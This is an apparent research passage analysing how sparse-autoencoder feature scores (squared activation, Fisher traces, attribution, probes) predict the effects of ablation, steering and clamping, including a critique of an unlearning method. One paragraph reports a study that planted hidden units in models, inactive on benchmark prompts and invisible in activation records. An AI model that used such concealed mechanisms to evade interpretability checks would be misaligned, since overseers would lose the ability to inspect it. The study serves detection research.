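Zero-ablation has the same effect on $h$ as moving the decoder vector from $d_j$ to zero, which is a single movement along $d_j$. As in pruning, the estimated effect of a particular change is half the curvature along that change, multiplied by its squared size. For a vector of weights this is

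$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, d_j^{\mathsf T}\, \mathcal{I}(d_j)\, d_j.$$

Under the reconstruction likelihood, the Fisher matrix is a multiple of the identity, so the result is the same for every direction of length one, $\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]/(2\sigma^2)$. This ranks the features in the same order as the trace. Under the output likelihood, the result is $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[z_j^2\, d_j^{\mathsf T} G\, d_j]$, which can rank them very differently.

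For example, take a hidden state with just two entries, where the later layers respond only to the first. Let $G$ have a first diagonal entry of 0.4 in uncertain contexts and 0.04 in predictable ones, with zeros elsewhere. Three invented features all have a squared-activation score of 1:

| Feature | Direction | Contexts where it fires | Reconstruction trace, with $\sigma^2 = 1$ | Output trace | $\mathbb{E}[z_j^2\, d_j^{\mathsf T} G\, d_j]$ |
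|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First entry | Uncertain | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | First entry | Predictable | 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| C | Second entry | Uncertain | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |

The reconstruction trace is the same for all three features. The output trace is different for B but the same for A and C, although removing C would leave the output unchanged.

Real models are also much more sensitive to some directions than to others. Picozzi measured the output Fisher matrix at the final hidden state, in standardised coordinates, for models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Between ranks 2 and 80, the sensitivity along each of the matrix's principal directions was roughly inversely proportional to its rank, which implies that the output is about 40 times as sensitive to the direction at rank 2 as to the one at rank 80. The trace divided by $D$ is the average sensitivity over all directions,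 so it can be far from the sensitivity along a particular $d_j$.

Respecting the length-one convention would make the output trace an even worse guide to ablation. A vector of fixed length can't move along its own direction, so the trace for the remaining movements is $\mathbb{E}[z_j^2(\operatorname{tr} G - d_j^{\mathsf T} G\, d_j)]$. This leaves out the movement that corresponds to ablation. In the table, feature A would score 0 and feature C would score 0.4, even though removing A has the larger effect.

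## When squared activation stands in for causal effect

Muhamed and colleagues' unlearning method picks features with high squared activation on the forget set, expecting the model's output to depend on them there. Their theorem about decoder weights can't justify this expectation because it concerns the reconstruction. A second theorem connects squared activation to the output, but it covers only one feature at a time, and a language model satisfies its premises only roughly.

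### The theorem

Muhamed and colleagues represent the output as a vector $Y$ of numbers, such as the logits. They define a feature's influence on a dataset as the average KL divergence of the ordinary output distribution from the distribution after zero-ablation. Their main premise describes what happens on an input $x$ when one sets feature $j$ to the value $a$:

$$Y \sim \mathcal{N}\big(b_j(x) + a\,u_j,\; \sigma^2 I\big).$$

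The vector $b_j(x)$ contains everything about the input except feature $j$, and $u_j$ is the direction and distance the output moves per unit of activation. The mean output therefore moves in a straight line as the activation goes from zero to its observed value. The output also has Gaussian noise with equal variance in every entry. Both $u_j$ and $\sigma$ are the same across all inputs and both datasets. The intervention changes feature $j$ and holds the other features and the error term fixed.

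The conclusion takes two steps. Removing the feature moves the mean of $Y$ by $-z_j u_j$. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same covariance $\sigma^2 I$ is the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma^2$, so averaging over the dataset gives

$$\text{Influence}_j = \frac{\lVert u_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\; \mathbb{E}[z_j^2].$$

For any one feature, influence is proportional to the squared-activation score, but the constant of proportionality contains $\lVert u_j \rVert^2$, which can differ between features. In an earlier version, Muhamed and colleagues described the Fisher information associated with a feature as "a principled approximation" of its causal influence. They now add that activation magnitude alone "need not rank different features by causal influence".

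They also list small reconstruction error and approximate independence between features among the premises, but the calculation uses neither, because it holds the error term fixed whatever its size and changes only one feature. Independence matters when one removes several features together. The mean then moves by the sum of the vectors $z_j u_j$, and the squared length of that sum includes a term $2 z_i z_j\,(u_i \cdot u_j)$ for each pair.

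### How far a language model satisfies the premises

For a given text, a language model's logits are fixed numbers, and only the next token is random, drawn from the softmax distribution. The model's outputs are therefore not Gaussian, and no one can measure $\sigma$ because it isn't a property of the model. This doesn't affect comparisons between features, since $\sigma$ is the same for all of them.

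Counting every logit equally does more harm. Suppose that removing one feature lowers all the logits by 0.1 in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The squared distance is 500, so the theorem gives an influence of $250/\sigma^2$, but the softmax probabilities don't change. Now suppose that removing another feature lowers only the logit of the most likely token, by 1. This changes the prediction, but the theorem gives an influence of only $0.5/\sigma^2$.

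The output Fisher matrix $G$ fixes this, because it comes from the model's actual next-token distribution. For a small ablation, the KL divergence is about $\tfrac{1}{2} z_j^2 s_j$, where

$$s_j = d_j^{\mathsf T} G\, d_j$$

is the output's sensitivity to the feature's direction. In this estimate $s_j$ takes the place of $\lVert u_j \rVert^2/\sigma^2$. Unlike the theorem's constant, it has a separate value at every token.

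The assumption that the mean output is proportional to the activation $z$ fails when the output saturates. If the mean output were $\tanh(z)$, raising the activation from 1 to 3 would multiply the squared activation by 9 but the influence by only 1.7. Squared activation would then overestimate the influence of the features that fire most strongly.

Under the theorem's premises, the KL divergence is exactly quadratic in the activation. Real models add further terms, and Picozzi derives the next one, which is cubic in the size of the edit. Part of this term comes from the softmax and depends on how skewed the logit changes are, with each token weighted by its probability. The rest comes from the later layers, which affect the logits nonlinearly.

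The softmax part of the cubic term can be substantial on its own. In the earlier example, the model gives "s" a probability of 0.9, and the feature adds its activation to the logit of "s". At an activation of 2, the quadratic estimate of the KL divergence from ablation is 0.180. Adding the cubic term raises it to 0.276, much closer to the exact 0.294. The logits in this example are linear in the activation, so the curvature of later layers contributes nothing. Inside a network, that contribution can dominate. Picozzi analyzed four prompts on Pythia-410M and found that the softmax part alone predicted the cubic term with an average error of 0.345. Including the curvature of the later layers reduced the error to 0.0176.

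In a related experiment, the quadratic form became less accurate as edits grew. Picozzi used it to compare two steering edits with the same intended effect, predicting the ratio of how much each would disturb the output. At three increasing edit sizes, the measured ratio averaged 0.918, 0.860 and 0.755 times the predicted ratio. The straight-line premise is therefore safest for weak activations, but squared activation ranks strong ones highest.

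Holding the other features fixed is easy in an experiment, but it affects what the result means. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* studies models in which a few huge entries of the hidden state put up to 99.9% of its variance along a single direction. An autoencoder can build this direction from several features that are only partly aligned with it and whose components in other directions cancel.

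For example, let two features have directions $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$ and activations of 5. Together they contribute $(8, 0)$ to the hidden state. Suppose the output responds only to the second entry, with a sensitivity of 0.01. Removing either feature alone changes that entry by 3, which has an effect of $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 9 \times 0.01 = 0.045$. Removing both leaves the second entry unchanged, so it has no effect.

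The paper's ablations fit this explanation. For the 50 features with the largest ablation effects in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, removing only the part perpendicular to the dominant direction caused 88–100% of the average damage from removing the whole feature. The theorem's formula can be accurate for each of these single ablations, but it would be a mistake to add up the influences of such features, or to conclude from one feature's influence that the group as a whole affects the output through those perpendicular parts.

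### Sensitivity that varies with context

The theorem's least realistic premise is that a feature has the same sensitivity everywhere. Without it, the average cost of an ablation over a dataset is

$$\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{KL}}] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[z_j^2 s_j] = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[s_j] + \operatorname{Cov}(z_j^2, s_j)\Big).$$

If $s_j$ is constant, the covariance is zero and the quadratic estimate reduces to the theorem's formula, with $s_j$ in place of $\lVert u_j \rVert^2/\sigma^2$. The squared-activation score therefore ranks features by the effect of ablating them if their average sensitivities are similar, the covariances are small, and the ablations are small enough for the quadratic estimate to hold.

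Sparse features can have a large covariance between squared activation and sensitivity. Suppose that a feature fires on 1% of tokens with an activation of 10, and that the output's sensitivity to its direction is 0.5 on those tokens and 0.01 on all others. Its squared-activation score is 1 and the average sensitivity is 0.0149, so their product is also 0.0149. But $\mathbb{E}[z_j^2 s_j]$ is 0.5, and the covariance accounts for 97% of it. The average sensitivity is misleading because 99% of the tokens it includes are ones where the feature is inactive and removing it has no effect.

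Squared activation can rank features correctly even when the covariance is large. A feature's causal effect also equals half its squared-activation score times a weighted average of the sensitivity, $\mathbb{E}[z_j^2 s_j]/\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]$, where each token's weight is proportional to the feature's squared activation there. This average is 0.5 in the example. If it were 0.5 for every feature, ranking by squared activation would exactly match ranking by causal effect, however large the covariances.

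The same effect appears in first-order estimates. Guo and colleagues show that the average attribution equals the average edit times the average gradient, plus a term they call the edit-gradient covariance. This covariance is nonzero when the size of the edit and the model's local response vary together, and their example is the ablation of a rarely firing feature. Suppose a feature fires on 1% of tokens with an activation of 10, and the output's slope along the feature's direction is 2 on those tokens and 0 elsewhere. Ablating the feature gives an average edit of −0.1, and the average slope is 0.02, so their product is −0.002. The average attribution is −0.2, a hundred times as large.

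Steering adds the same vector in every context, so, as Guo and colleagues note, the covariance vanishes. The quadratic estimate of the effect of steering by a small amount $\alpha$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}[s_j]$, which doesn't include the feature's activation. A squared-activation ranking that works well for ablation could therefore be useless for predicting how much steering each feature would change the output.

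### A stronger activation with a smaller effect

Differences in average sensitivity are enough to reverse a ranking even without any covariance. Consider a hidden state with two entries and, at every token,

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.09 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A direction that raises only the logit of a token with probability 0.9, by 1 per unit step, has a sensitivity of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. Feature A points along the first axis with a constant activation of 1, and feature B points along the second axis with a constant activation of 2.

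| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared activation, $z_j^2$ | 1 | 4 |
| Output trace, $z_j^2 \operatorname{tr} G$ | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Sensitivity, $s_j$ | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Ablation cost, $\tfrac{1}{2} z_j^2 s_j$ | 0.045 | 0.020 |

B has four times the squared activation of A and, because both features have the same $\operatorname{tr} G = 0.10$, four times the output trace. The reconstruction trace would also rank B first, since it is proportional to squared activation. But removing A has more than twice the effect of removing B.

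B would need an activation above 3 to overtake A, because the output is nine times as sensitive to A's direction and the activation is squared. In general, a feature with lower sensitivity can compensate with an activation larger by the square root of the sensitivity ratio. The roughly 40-fold difference that Picozzi found between the 2nd and 80th principal directions of $G$ would require an activation about 6 times as large. Across all of $G$, Picozzi reports a ratio of $10^5$ to $10^7$ between the largest and smallest sensitivities, which would require activations hundreds or thousands of times as large.

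Those are extremes, and decoder directions could be much more alike. Suppose that $G$ has 1,024 principal directions whose sensitivities are inversely proportional to their rank, which extends the pattern Picozzi observed for ranks 2 to 80. A random direction of length one mixes all of them, so the standard deviation of its sensitivity would be only about 24% of the mean. Squared activations can differ by factors of hundreds, so they would almost always determine which of two features with random directions has the larger effect.

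But trained features aren't random directions. The output is probably unusually sensitive to the direction of a feature that fires on apostrophes and helps the model predict "s". Another feature might represent something that later layers rarely use. Picozzi measured a rank correlation of 0.896 between activation magnitude and the exact effect of ablation, which suggests that activation often outweighs these differences in sensitivity.

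### The same feature on two datasets

The theorem gives better support to the importance ratio. Dividing a feature's influence on the forget set $F$ by its influence on the retain set $R$ gives

$$\frac{\text{Influence}_F}{\text{Influence}_R} = \frac{\lVert u_j \rVert^2\, \mathbb{E}_F[z_j^2] / (2\sigma^2)}{\lVert u_j \rVert^2\, \mathbb{E}_R[z_j^2] / (2\sigma^2)} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_F[z_j^2]}{\mathbb{E}_R[z_j^2]}.$$

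The unknown sensitivity cancels, so the ratios for features A and B would depend only on where each feature fires, not on its direction. The cancellation requires that the feature has some effect on the output and fires at least sometimes on the retain set.

It also requires that sensitivity is the same on both datasets. If it isn't, the true ratio is the importance ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two weighted average sensitivities. Suppose that a feature's squared-activation score is 4 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set, while its sensitivity is 0.01 on the forget set and 0.09 on the retain set. The importance ratio is 4, but the ratio of influences is

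$$\frac{4 \times 0.01}{1 \times 0.09} \approx 0.44.$$

Removing this feature would disturb the retain text more than twice as much as the forget text. An unlearning method that relied on the ratio of 4 would still have selected it for removal, because that ratio suggests a larger effect on the forget text.

Sensitivity could differ this much if the model predicts one dataset far more confidently than the other. In one test, Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the Harry Potter books for five epochs and then tried to make it forget them, using a fan encyclopedia as the retain set. Where such a model has memorised a passage, it gives the next token a probability close to 1, so small changes in the logits hardly alter the prediction. Sensitivity on the forget set would then be low for many features.

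But a change in sensitivity that all features share would not affect the selection. If every feature were nine times as sensitive on the retain set, every true ratio would be one-ninth of the importance ratio, and the order would stay the same. Muhamed and colleagues keep the features above a percentile of the ratios, so they would keep the same features. The selection goes wrong only when sensitivity changes by different factors for different features. For instance, a feature with an importance ratio of 2 and equal sensitivities on both datasets has a true ratio of 2. It should rank above the feature in the calculation, but the importance ratio ranks it below.

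Sensitivity also fails to cancel for features that rarely fire on the retain set. Their ratio is the forget score divided by the small constant $\delta$, which is the same for all of them, so they are ranked by forget score. This ranking compares different features on one dataset, where sensitivity doesn't cancel. Muhamed and colleagues therefore limit their result to ratios that don't use the constant, which may exclude the features specific to the forbidden topic.

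The final step of the method compares different features in any case. About 800 features pass the ratio cut, and this step ranks them by forget score and keeps about 20. The theorem does not support excluding the other 780 or so. If features A and B both passed the cut, this step would rank B above A, even though removing A has the larger effect.

The sort is still useful because it excludes high-ratio features that almost never fire. Sorting the 800 features by their estimated ablation effect on the forget set, $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_F[z_j^2 s_j]$, would keep this benefit and also account for sensitivity. Backward passes from sampled next tokens can estimate this quantity for all the features at once. Zero-ablating each feature directly is another option, since there are only 800 to test instead of 16,000.

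### Clamping to a large negative value

The theorem concerns zero-ablation, but the unlearning method sets the selected features to a negative value $-c$. The edit to the hidden state is then $-(z_j + c)\,d_j$. Muhamed and colleagues note that extending the linear model to this case replaces $z_j^2$ with $(z_j + c)^2$. When $c$ is large, this nearly eliminates the role of activation:

| Clamp | Squared edit at $z_j = 0$ | Squared edit at $z_j = 10$ | Ratio |
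|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 0$ (zero-ablation) | 0 | 100 | undefined |
| $c = 25$ | 625 | 1,225 | 1.96 |
| $c = 100$ | 10,000 | 12,100 | 1.21 |
| $c = 500$ | 250,000 | 260,100 | 1.04 |

The best configurations for both biology and cybersecurity used $c = 500$. At that value, the squared edit to a feature with an activation of 10 is only 4% larger than the squared edit to an inactive feature. Under the linear model, differences in influence between features therefore depend almost entirely on sensitivity. A feature with a sensitivity of 0.09 would have about nine times the influence of one with 0.01, whichever fires more strongly.

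Under clamping, the importance ratio also no longer indicates how much more a feature influences the forget set than the retain set. Clamping a feature at every token of both datasets would make the average squared edit close to 250,000 on each. With equal sensitivities, the influence would then be about the same on both, even for a feature with an importance ratio of 1,000. The method's precision therefore has to come from the classifier that decides which inputs to edit.

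Static clamping edits a feature only at tokens where it fires, so the average squared edit is roughly $c^2$ times the firing frequency. Features P and Q from the earlier example fire on 20% and 5% of forget tokens, with activations of 1 and 6. Q has nine times the squared-activation score of P, but at $c = 500$ the average squared edit is about 50,200 for P and 12,800 for Q. Under the linear model, ranking features by how often they fire, as Farrell and colleagues do, is therefore the better choice for this intervention.

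When Muhamed and colleagues compared the two selection rules under static clamping, the squared-activation rule gave better unlearning. The linear theory doesn't predict this advantage, at least at the larger clamp values. The rule may have found features to which the output is more sensitive, or it may have done better because it uses the retain set differently. Either way, the result is very weak evidence for the theorem.

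Clamping several features together also undermines the assumption Muhamed and colleagues use to justify neglecting cross-terms, which is that features are sufficiently sparse or uncorrelated. Sparsity helps with zero-ablation, because two features that rarely fire on the same token rarely have a nonzero product $z_i z_j$. But once the classifier flags an input, the method clamps all the selected features at every token. With 20 features, this produces 190 pairs of large simultaneous edits, whose effects can reinforce or cancel each other even if the features never fire together.

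All these calculations also use the linear model far outside the range where Muhamed and colleagues assume it holds, from zero to the observed activation. The evolution feature that Farrell and colleagues studied reached 10.88 on text about hazardous biology. A clamp at −500 is 46 times as far from zero, and negative activations never occur naturally.

The quadratic formula would be inaccurate at this distance even if the model's logits were perfectly linear. In the example where "s" has a probability of 0.9 and the feature adds its activation to the logit of "s", moving the activation from 0 to −500 gives an estimated KL divergence of 11,250. The exact value is about 448. Once the probability of "s" is close to zero, the divergence grows in proportion to $c$ instead of $c^2$. The layers between the autoencoder and the output add further nonlinearity. Many of them rescale the hidden state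 to a standard size, so a sufficiently large edit mostly determines the direction of the hidden state, and making the edit larger changes little.

Muhamed and colleagues found that, with 10 or 20 features, accuracy on the biology questions had already fallen sharply at $c = 25$ and was stable from 100 to 500. The linear model predicts roughly 25 times as much influence at 500 as at 100. Accuracy is too coarse to test that prediction, because it can't fall much further once the model is guessing, but its stability suggests that the extra distance caused little additional forgetting. At $c = 25$, activation would still noticeably affect the size of the edit, and the edit would be closer to the range where sensitivity at the original hidden state is informative.

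## What activation data cannot reveal about an intervention

In the earlier example of prompts about national languages, removing one feature from Gemma-2-9B raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues took this feature from a ranking by FDFI, a method that fits a linear prediction of the right answer's log-probability from the features' activations, then adjusts each feature's importance for its correlations with the others. The feature ranked 23rd of the 39 selected for the task. Removing the top-ranked feature on the same prompt raised the probability only to 0.353.

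Squared activation would have put these two features in the same order. Ablating the top-ranked feature moved the hidden states by a total distance of 97.0, compared with 24.2 for the other feature. The square of this distance is the sum of the feature's squared activations over the edited tokens, so the top-ranked feature's sum was 16 times as large on this prompt. Attribution ranked the two correctly. It predicted a change of 0.012 standard deviations of the log-probability for the top-ranked feature and 0.224 for the other, and the actual changes were 0.015 and 0.201.

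Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that considered only cases where attribution had selected the more effective set of features. So the example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

### Different models with identical records

Suppose that someone records a model's hidden states and outputs on many prompts, but can't inspect or run the later layers separately. Take a hidden state with two entries and two prompts, which give the states (1, 0) and (3, 0) and the outputs 2 and 6. At least three different versions of the later layers fit these records:

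| Output as a function of the hidden state | At (1, 0) | At (3, 0) | Effect of steering by 1 along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2h_1$ | 2 | 6 | +1.2 |
| $2h_1 + 5h_2$ | 2 | 6 | +5.2 |
| $2h_1 - 5h_2$ | 2 | 6 | −2.8 |

A feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) has the same activations and the same correlation with the output in all three cases, but steering along it raises the output in two cases and lowers it in the third. We can't distinguish these cases from the records because the second entry never varies.

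Guo and colleagues prove a general version. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the observed hidden states and $F$ the output as a function of the hidden state. Choose any vector $\zeta$ that is perpendicular to all the differences $x_i - x_1$, and define

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_1).$$

The added term is zero at every observed state, so $F_\zeta$ reproduces all the recorded outputs, but its gradient differs from that of $F$ by $\zeta$ everywhere. If an intervention adds $\bar u$ to the hidden state on average, replacing $F$ with $F_\zeta$ changes both its attribution and its actual average effect by $\bar u \cdot \zeta$. Since $\zeta$ can be arbitrarily long and its sign can be reversed, the records are compatible with any effect, positive or negative, unless $\bar u$ is exactly a linear combination of the observed differences.

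Any score computed from the recorded activations and outputs is the same under $F$ and $F_\zeta$. This includes correlations, differences between class means, statistical tests and regression coefficients. It also includes firing frequency, squared activation and the decoder Fisher trace under the reconstruction likelihood, which don't use the output. Attribution, the output Fisher matrix and direct ablation require the later layers, so this doesn't apply to them.

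The proof extends an argument about classifiers from *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020). In the paper's example, a bank scores loan applicants by 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income. If everyone's taxes are exactly 0.4 × income, the bank can add 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score without changing any decision. The gradient is now 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, which makes the 0.9 for gender look negligible.

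The gradient still correctly predicts what would happen if someone's taxes changed while their income stayed fixed. But that never happens among real applicants, so the gradient is a poor explanation of the bank's decisions. Likewise, an attribution could accurately predict the effect of intervening on a feature and still be a poor guide to how the model uses that feature on ordinary text.

### How much the proof assumes

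The proof requires a class of possible models broad enough that adding a linear function to any allowed output function gives another allowed one. This class includes impossible models, because a log-probability can't exceed zero and $F_\zeta$ does so for some inputs. Adding the linear term to the answer's logit instead avoids this problem and leaves the slope equally unconstrained. Guo and colleagues note that limiting how sharply the output can curve doesn't help, because a linear term adds no curvature.

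Knowing a limit on the slope narrows the range of possible effects. In the two-prompt example, if we knew that the output was linear with a gradient of length at most 3, the effect of steering would lie between about −0.6 and 3.0, so its sign would still be unknown.

Although architecture and training constrain real models, a language model can have effects that never appear in its recorded activations. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such models by adding small units to four pretrained models and setting each unit's threshold above the highest input it received on any benchmark prompt. The units are inactive on all those prompts, but an intervention that pushes the hidden state far enough can activate them.

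One of Liu and Chen's tasks is to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase like "The king from Paris said that". They used an optimisation method to find directions that change the pronoun. For the three most easily detected types of unit, 81–100% of the successful interventions got more than half of their effect from the planted units.

This shows that hidden effects can occur in language models, but not that ordinary training produces them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons operating outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, a search that excluded the natural direction for grammatical agreement found that about 30% of its successful interventions were candidates for hidden effects. These experiments didn't use sparse autoencoder features, which could behave differently.

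The proof also requires the average edit to lie at least partly outside the span of the observed differences. Guo and colleagues measured this within groups of prompts that had the same task, answer and length, because mixing groups would mostly reveal differences between answers. For steering, the median share of the edit's length outside the span was 99.94–99.97%. But no group had more than eleven prompts, so the observed differences spanned at most ten of the 3,584 dimensions in Gemma-2-9B's hidden state. Even a random direction would lie about 99.9% outside such a span, so the high share is mostly a result of the small groups and is very little evidence about the model.

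### What more data would change

If hidden states vary in every direction, enough prompts will leave no perpendicular vector $\zeta$, and the proof no longer applies. In the best case, hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, and regressing the output on the *entire* hidden state gives the average gradient exactly. One could then predict the average effect of a small steering edit from records alone. Averaging squared activation over more text would still not help, because squared activation contains no information about the output.

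Hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found appreciable variation in 57–63 of 4,096 dimensions in a Llama model and 116–139 of 2,048 in a Qwen model. These counts came from 200 prompts, so they could not have exceeded 200. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that most of the residual stream's thousands of dimensions contribute little variation. The large background part it studied had an effective dimension of only 33 to 65.

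The proof requires directions along which hidden states don't vary at all, while these results show only directions along which they vary little. Slopes are still hard to estimate along such directions. If the standard deviation of hidden states is 100 times smaller along one direction than along another, estimating the slope with the same precision takes roughly 10,000 times as many prompts, other things being equal.

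Even unlimited activation data might not determine an intervention's effect if the hidden states lie on a curved surface. Suppose they all lie on the circle $h_1^2 + h_2^2 = 1$. Their differences span the whole plane, but the output functions $F$ and $F + c\,(h_1^2 + h_2^2 - 1)$ agree at every observed state. At the state (1, 0), their slopes along the first entry differ by $2c$. Setting that entry to zero moves the state to the centre of the circle, where the two outputs differ by $c$. Anders and colleagues prove more generally that one can choose the slopes perpendicular to such a surface freely without changing the function on it.

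Some evidence suggests that hidden states have this kind of shape. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) found that in five of seven models, nearby hidden states occupied fewer dimensions in deeper layers, while the full set of hidden states spread over more dimensions. This pattern is consistent with a curved surface, although a finite sample can't show that the states lie exactly on one.

Interventions also tend to produce states that the model wouldn't reach on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that for nearly every shape of data region, swapping single entries between natural states eventually gives an unnatural one. They also found that replacing hidden states with an autoencoder's reconstructions shifted the states away from the natural distribution. Some of these shifts are harmless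 because they don't affect what the later layers compute.

Activation can still correlate strongly with effect, as Picozzi found with a measured correlation of 0.896. But one can only discover such a correlation by intervening on the model or computing its gradients.

Anyone who has the model's weights can run one backward pass to get the slope at an observed state in every direction, including directions in which the states never vary. The slope determines the effect of a sufficiently small edit, but not of a large one. Liu and Chen planted units whose output is zero at and just around every benchmark state, so their slopes there are zero too. Finding these units' effect on a particular large edit requires examining the model along that edit or running the model with the edit applied.

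### Why a probe and an intervention disagree

A correlation or rank test does not predict the size of an intervention's effect. Guo and colleagues predict it with a linear probe, which regresses the output on the score $d_j \cdot h$ at the last prompt token. The predicted effect, $\rho$, is the regression coefficient times the average change the intervention makes to this score.

They split the difference between $\rho$ and the attribution, $\alpha$, into three parts. Let $\Delta$ be the edit on a given prompt, $g$ the gradient, and $\bar u$ and $\bar g$ their averages. Let $\beta_*$ be the slope from a least-squares regression of the output on the entire hidden state. Finally, let $v$ be the change in the entire hidden state that usually accompanies a change in the probe's score as large as the one the edit makes. The probe's prediction is then $v \cdot \beta_*$, and

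$$\rho - \alpha = \underbrace{v \cdot (\beta_* - \bar g)}_{\text{Stein residual}} + \underbrace{(v - \bar u) \cdot \bar g}_{\text{omitted variable}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta - \bar u)\cdot(g - \bar g)\big]}_{\text{edit-gradient covariance}}.$$

The first two terms add up to $v \cdot \beta_* - \bar u \cdot \bar g$, and the attribution is $\bar u \cdot \bar g$ plus the covariance, so the equation is exact. In each of these examples from the paper, only one part is nonzero:

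| Part | Hidden states | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | −1 and 1, equally often | $h^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted variable | $(x, x)$, with $x$ varying | $h_2$ | Add 1 to $h_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance | 0 and 2, equally often | $h^2/4$ | Remove $h$ | −0.5 | −1 |

The Stein residual arises because a regression measures how the output differs between prompts, while a gradient measures how it changes around one prompt. For example, the line through the points of $h^3$ at $h = -1$ and $h = 1$ has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. The residual vanishes if the output is linear or the hidden states are Gaussian.

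In the omitted-variable case, the two entries are always equal and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first entry fits the data perfectly and predicts an effect of 1. But the intervention changes only the first entry, so the output does not change. This is a risk with sparse autoencoders because they can split one concept across several correlated features.

The edit-gradient covariance, which is zero for steering, accounts for the whole gap in the last row. But in that row, the probe's estimate matches the true effect of ablation. Removing $h$ lowers the output by 1 when $h = 2$ and doesn't change it when $h = 0$, so the average effect is −0.5. The attribution of −1 overstates this effect because the slope shrinks as $h$ approaches zero. The decomposition explains how far a probe's estimate is from the attribution, which isn't always how far it is from the true effect.

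A probe's accuracy can be a poor guide to what a model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers removed the information a probe had identified and found that the probe's performance does not necessarily match how important that information is for the task.

### Testing predictions on real models

Guo and colleagues studied GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one autoencoder at one layer. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and used the log-probability of the right answer to measure effects on 1,755 others.

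For features that FDFI selected, the attribution of a steering edit was typically only 2.8–4.6% of the probe coefficient. The Stein residual and the omitted variable had median sizes of 58–92% and 41–59% of the coefficient, respectively. Noise in the estimated coefficients could exaggerate the gap between attribution and coefficient, but in simulations noise alone gave median ratios of 7–23%.

In tests with small steering edits on the 380 feature-task pairs with the largest coefficients, attribution always had the right sign, and its typical size was correct to within 0.1%. The probe coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large. The attributions' agreement with the edits mostly confirms that the gradients are correct, since the edits usually changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%.

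In the harder test of ablating single features, attribution predicted the correct sign in 91–97% of cases when the effect was nonzero, and the probe did so in 17–35%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to probes in general, because this one reads only the last token and a prediction of zero counts as wrong. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe predicted little or no effect for about 39–42% of the selected pairs with non-negligible attribution, nearly always because the feature never fired at the last token.

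Averaging the probe's input over all tokens largely fixed this, but the probe still typically predicted effects 3 to 18 times as large as the attribution. Attribution also predicted the size of effects less reliably than their sign. Its average correlation with the real ablation effects within a task was 0.94 for GPT-2 and 0.97 for Llama, but only 0.60 and 0.57 for the two Gemma models.

Guo and colleagues compared selection rules by choosing up to ten features per task with each rule and ablating each set on held-out prompts. The sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in all 28 combinations of model and task. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, the average effect was 2.17 standard deviations for attribution and 0.03 for probe coefficients. Many features with large probe coefficients probably fire rarely, so ablating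 them changes little. But attribution still did better after adjusting for the size of the edits.

Attribution has a built-in advantage in this test because it chooses the set with the largest predicted effect on the same output that the test measures. It did better than FDFI in 23 of the 28 combinations but worse on average in Gemma-2-2B, and the uncertainty interval for the overall difference ran from −0.18 to 1.44. The experiment didn't include squared activation as a selection rule, so its rank among these methods is unknown.

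### How large an edit can be

Guo and colleagues also increased the steering strength until the attributions stopped being accurate. They expressed the larger steps as multiples of each feature's maximum activation on the evaluation prompts. At one maximum activation, the attribution was wrong by more than half its own size for 4–24% of the FDFI-selected pairs. At five times the maximum, it was wrong by that much for 65–74% of them.

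It also became worse at finding the most effective feature. The next table shows how many times, out of 28 combinations of model and task, each score gave the top rank to the feature with the largest steering response per unit of edit. Choosing at random would succeed about 3.3 times.

| Steering step | Attribution | FDFI | Probe coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation of the feature's score | 28 | 4 | 2 |
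| 10 standard deviations | 17 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 maximum activation | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 maximum activations | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 maximum activations | 5 | 2 | 3 |

These figures are probably optimistic for ordinary steering, which pushes in only one direction. Guo and colleagues steered in both directions and used half the difference, which cancels the leading error from curvature. For example, if the output is $h + h^2$ and $h$ starts at 0, steering by 0.5 raises the output by 0.75 and steering by −0.5 lowers it by 0.25. Half the difference is 0.5, which matches the attribution exactly, even though the attribution is wrong for both edits.

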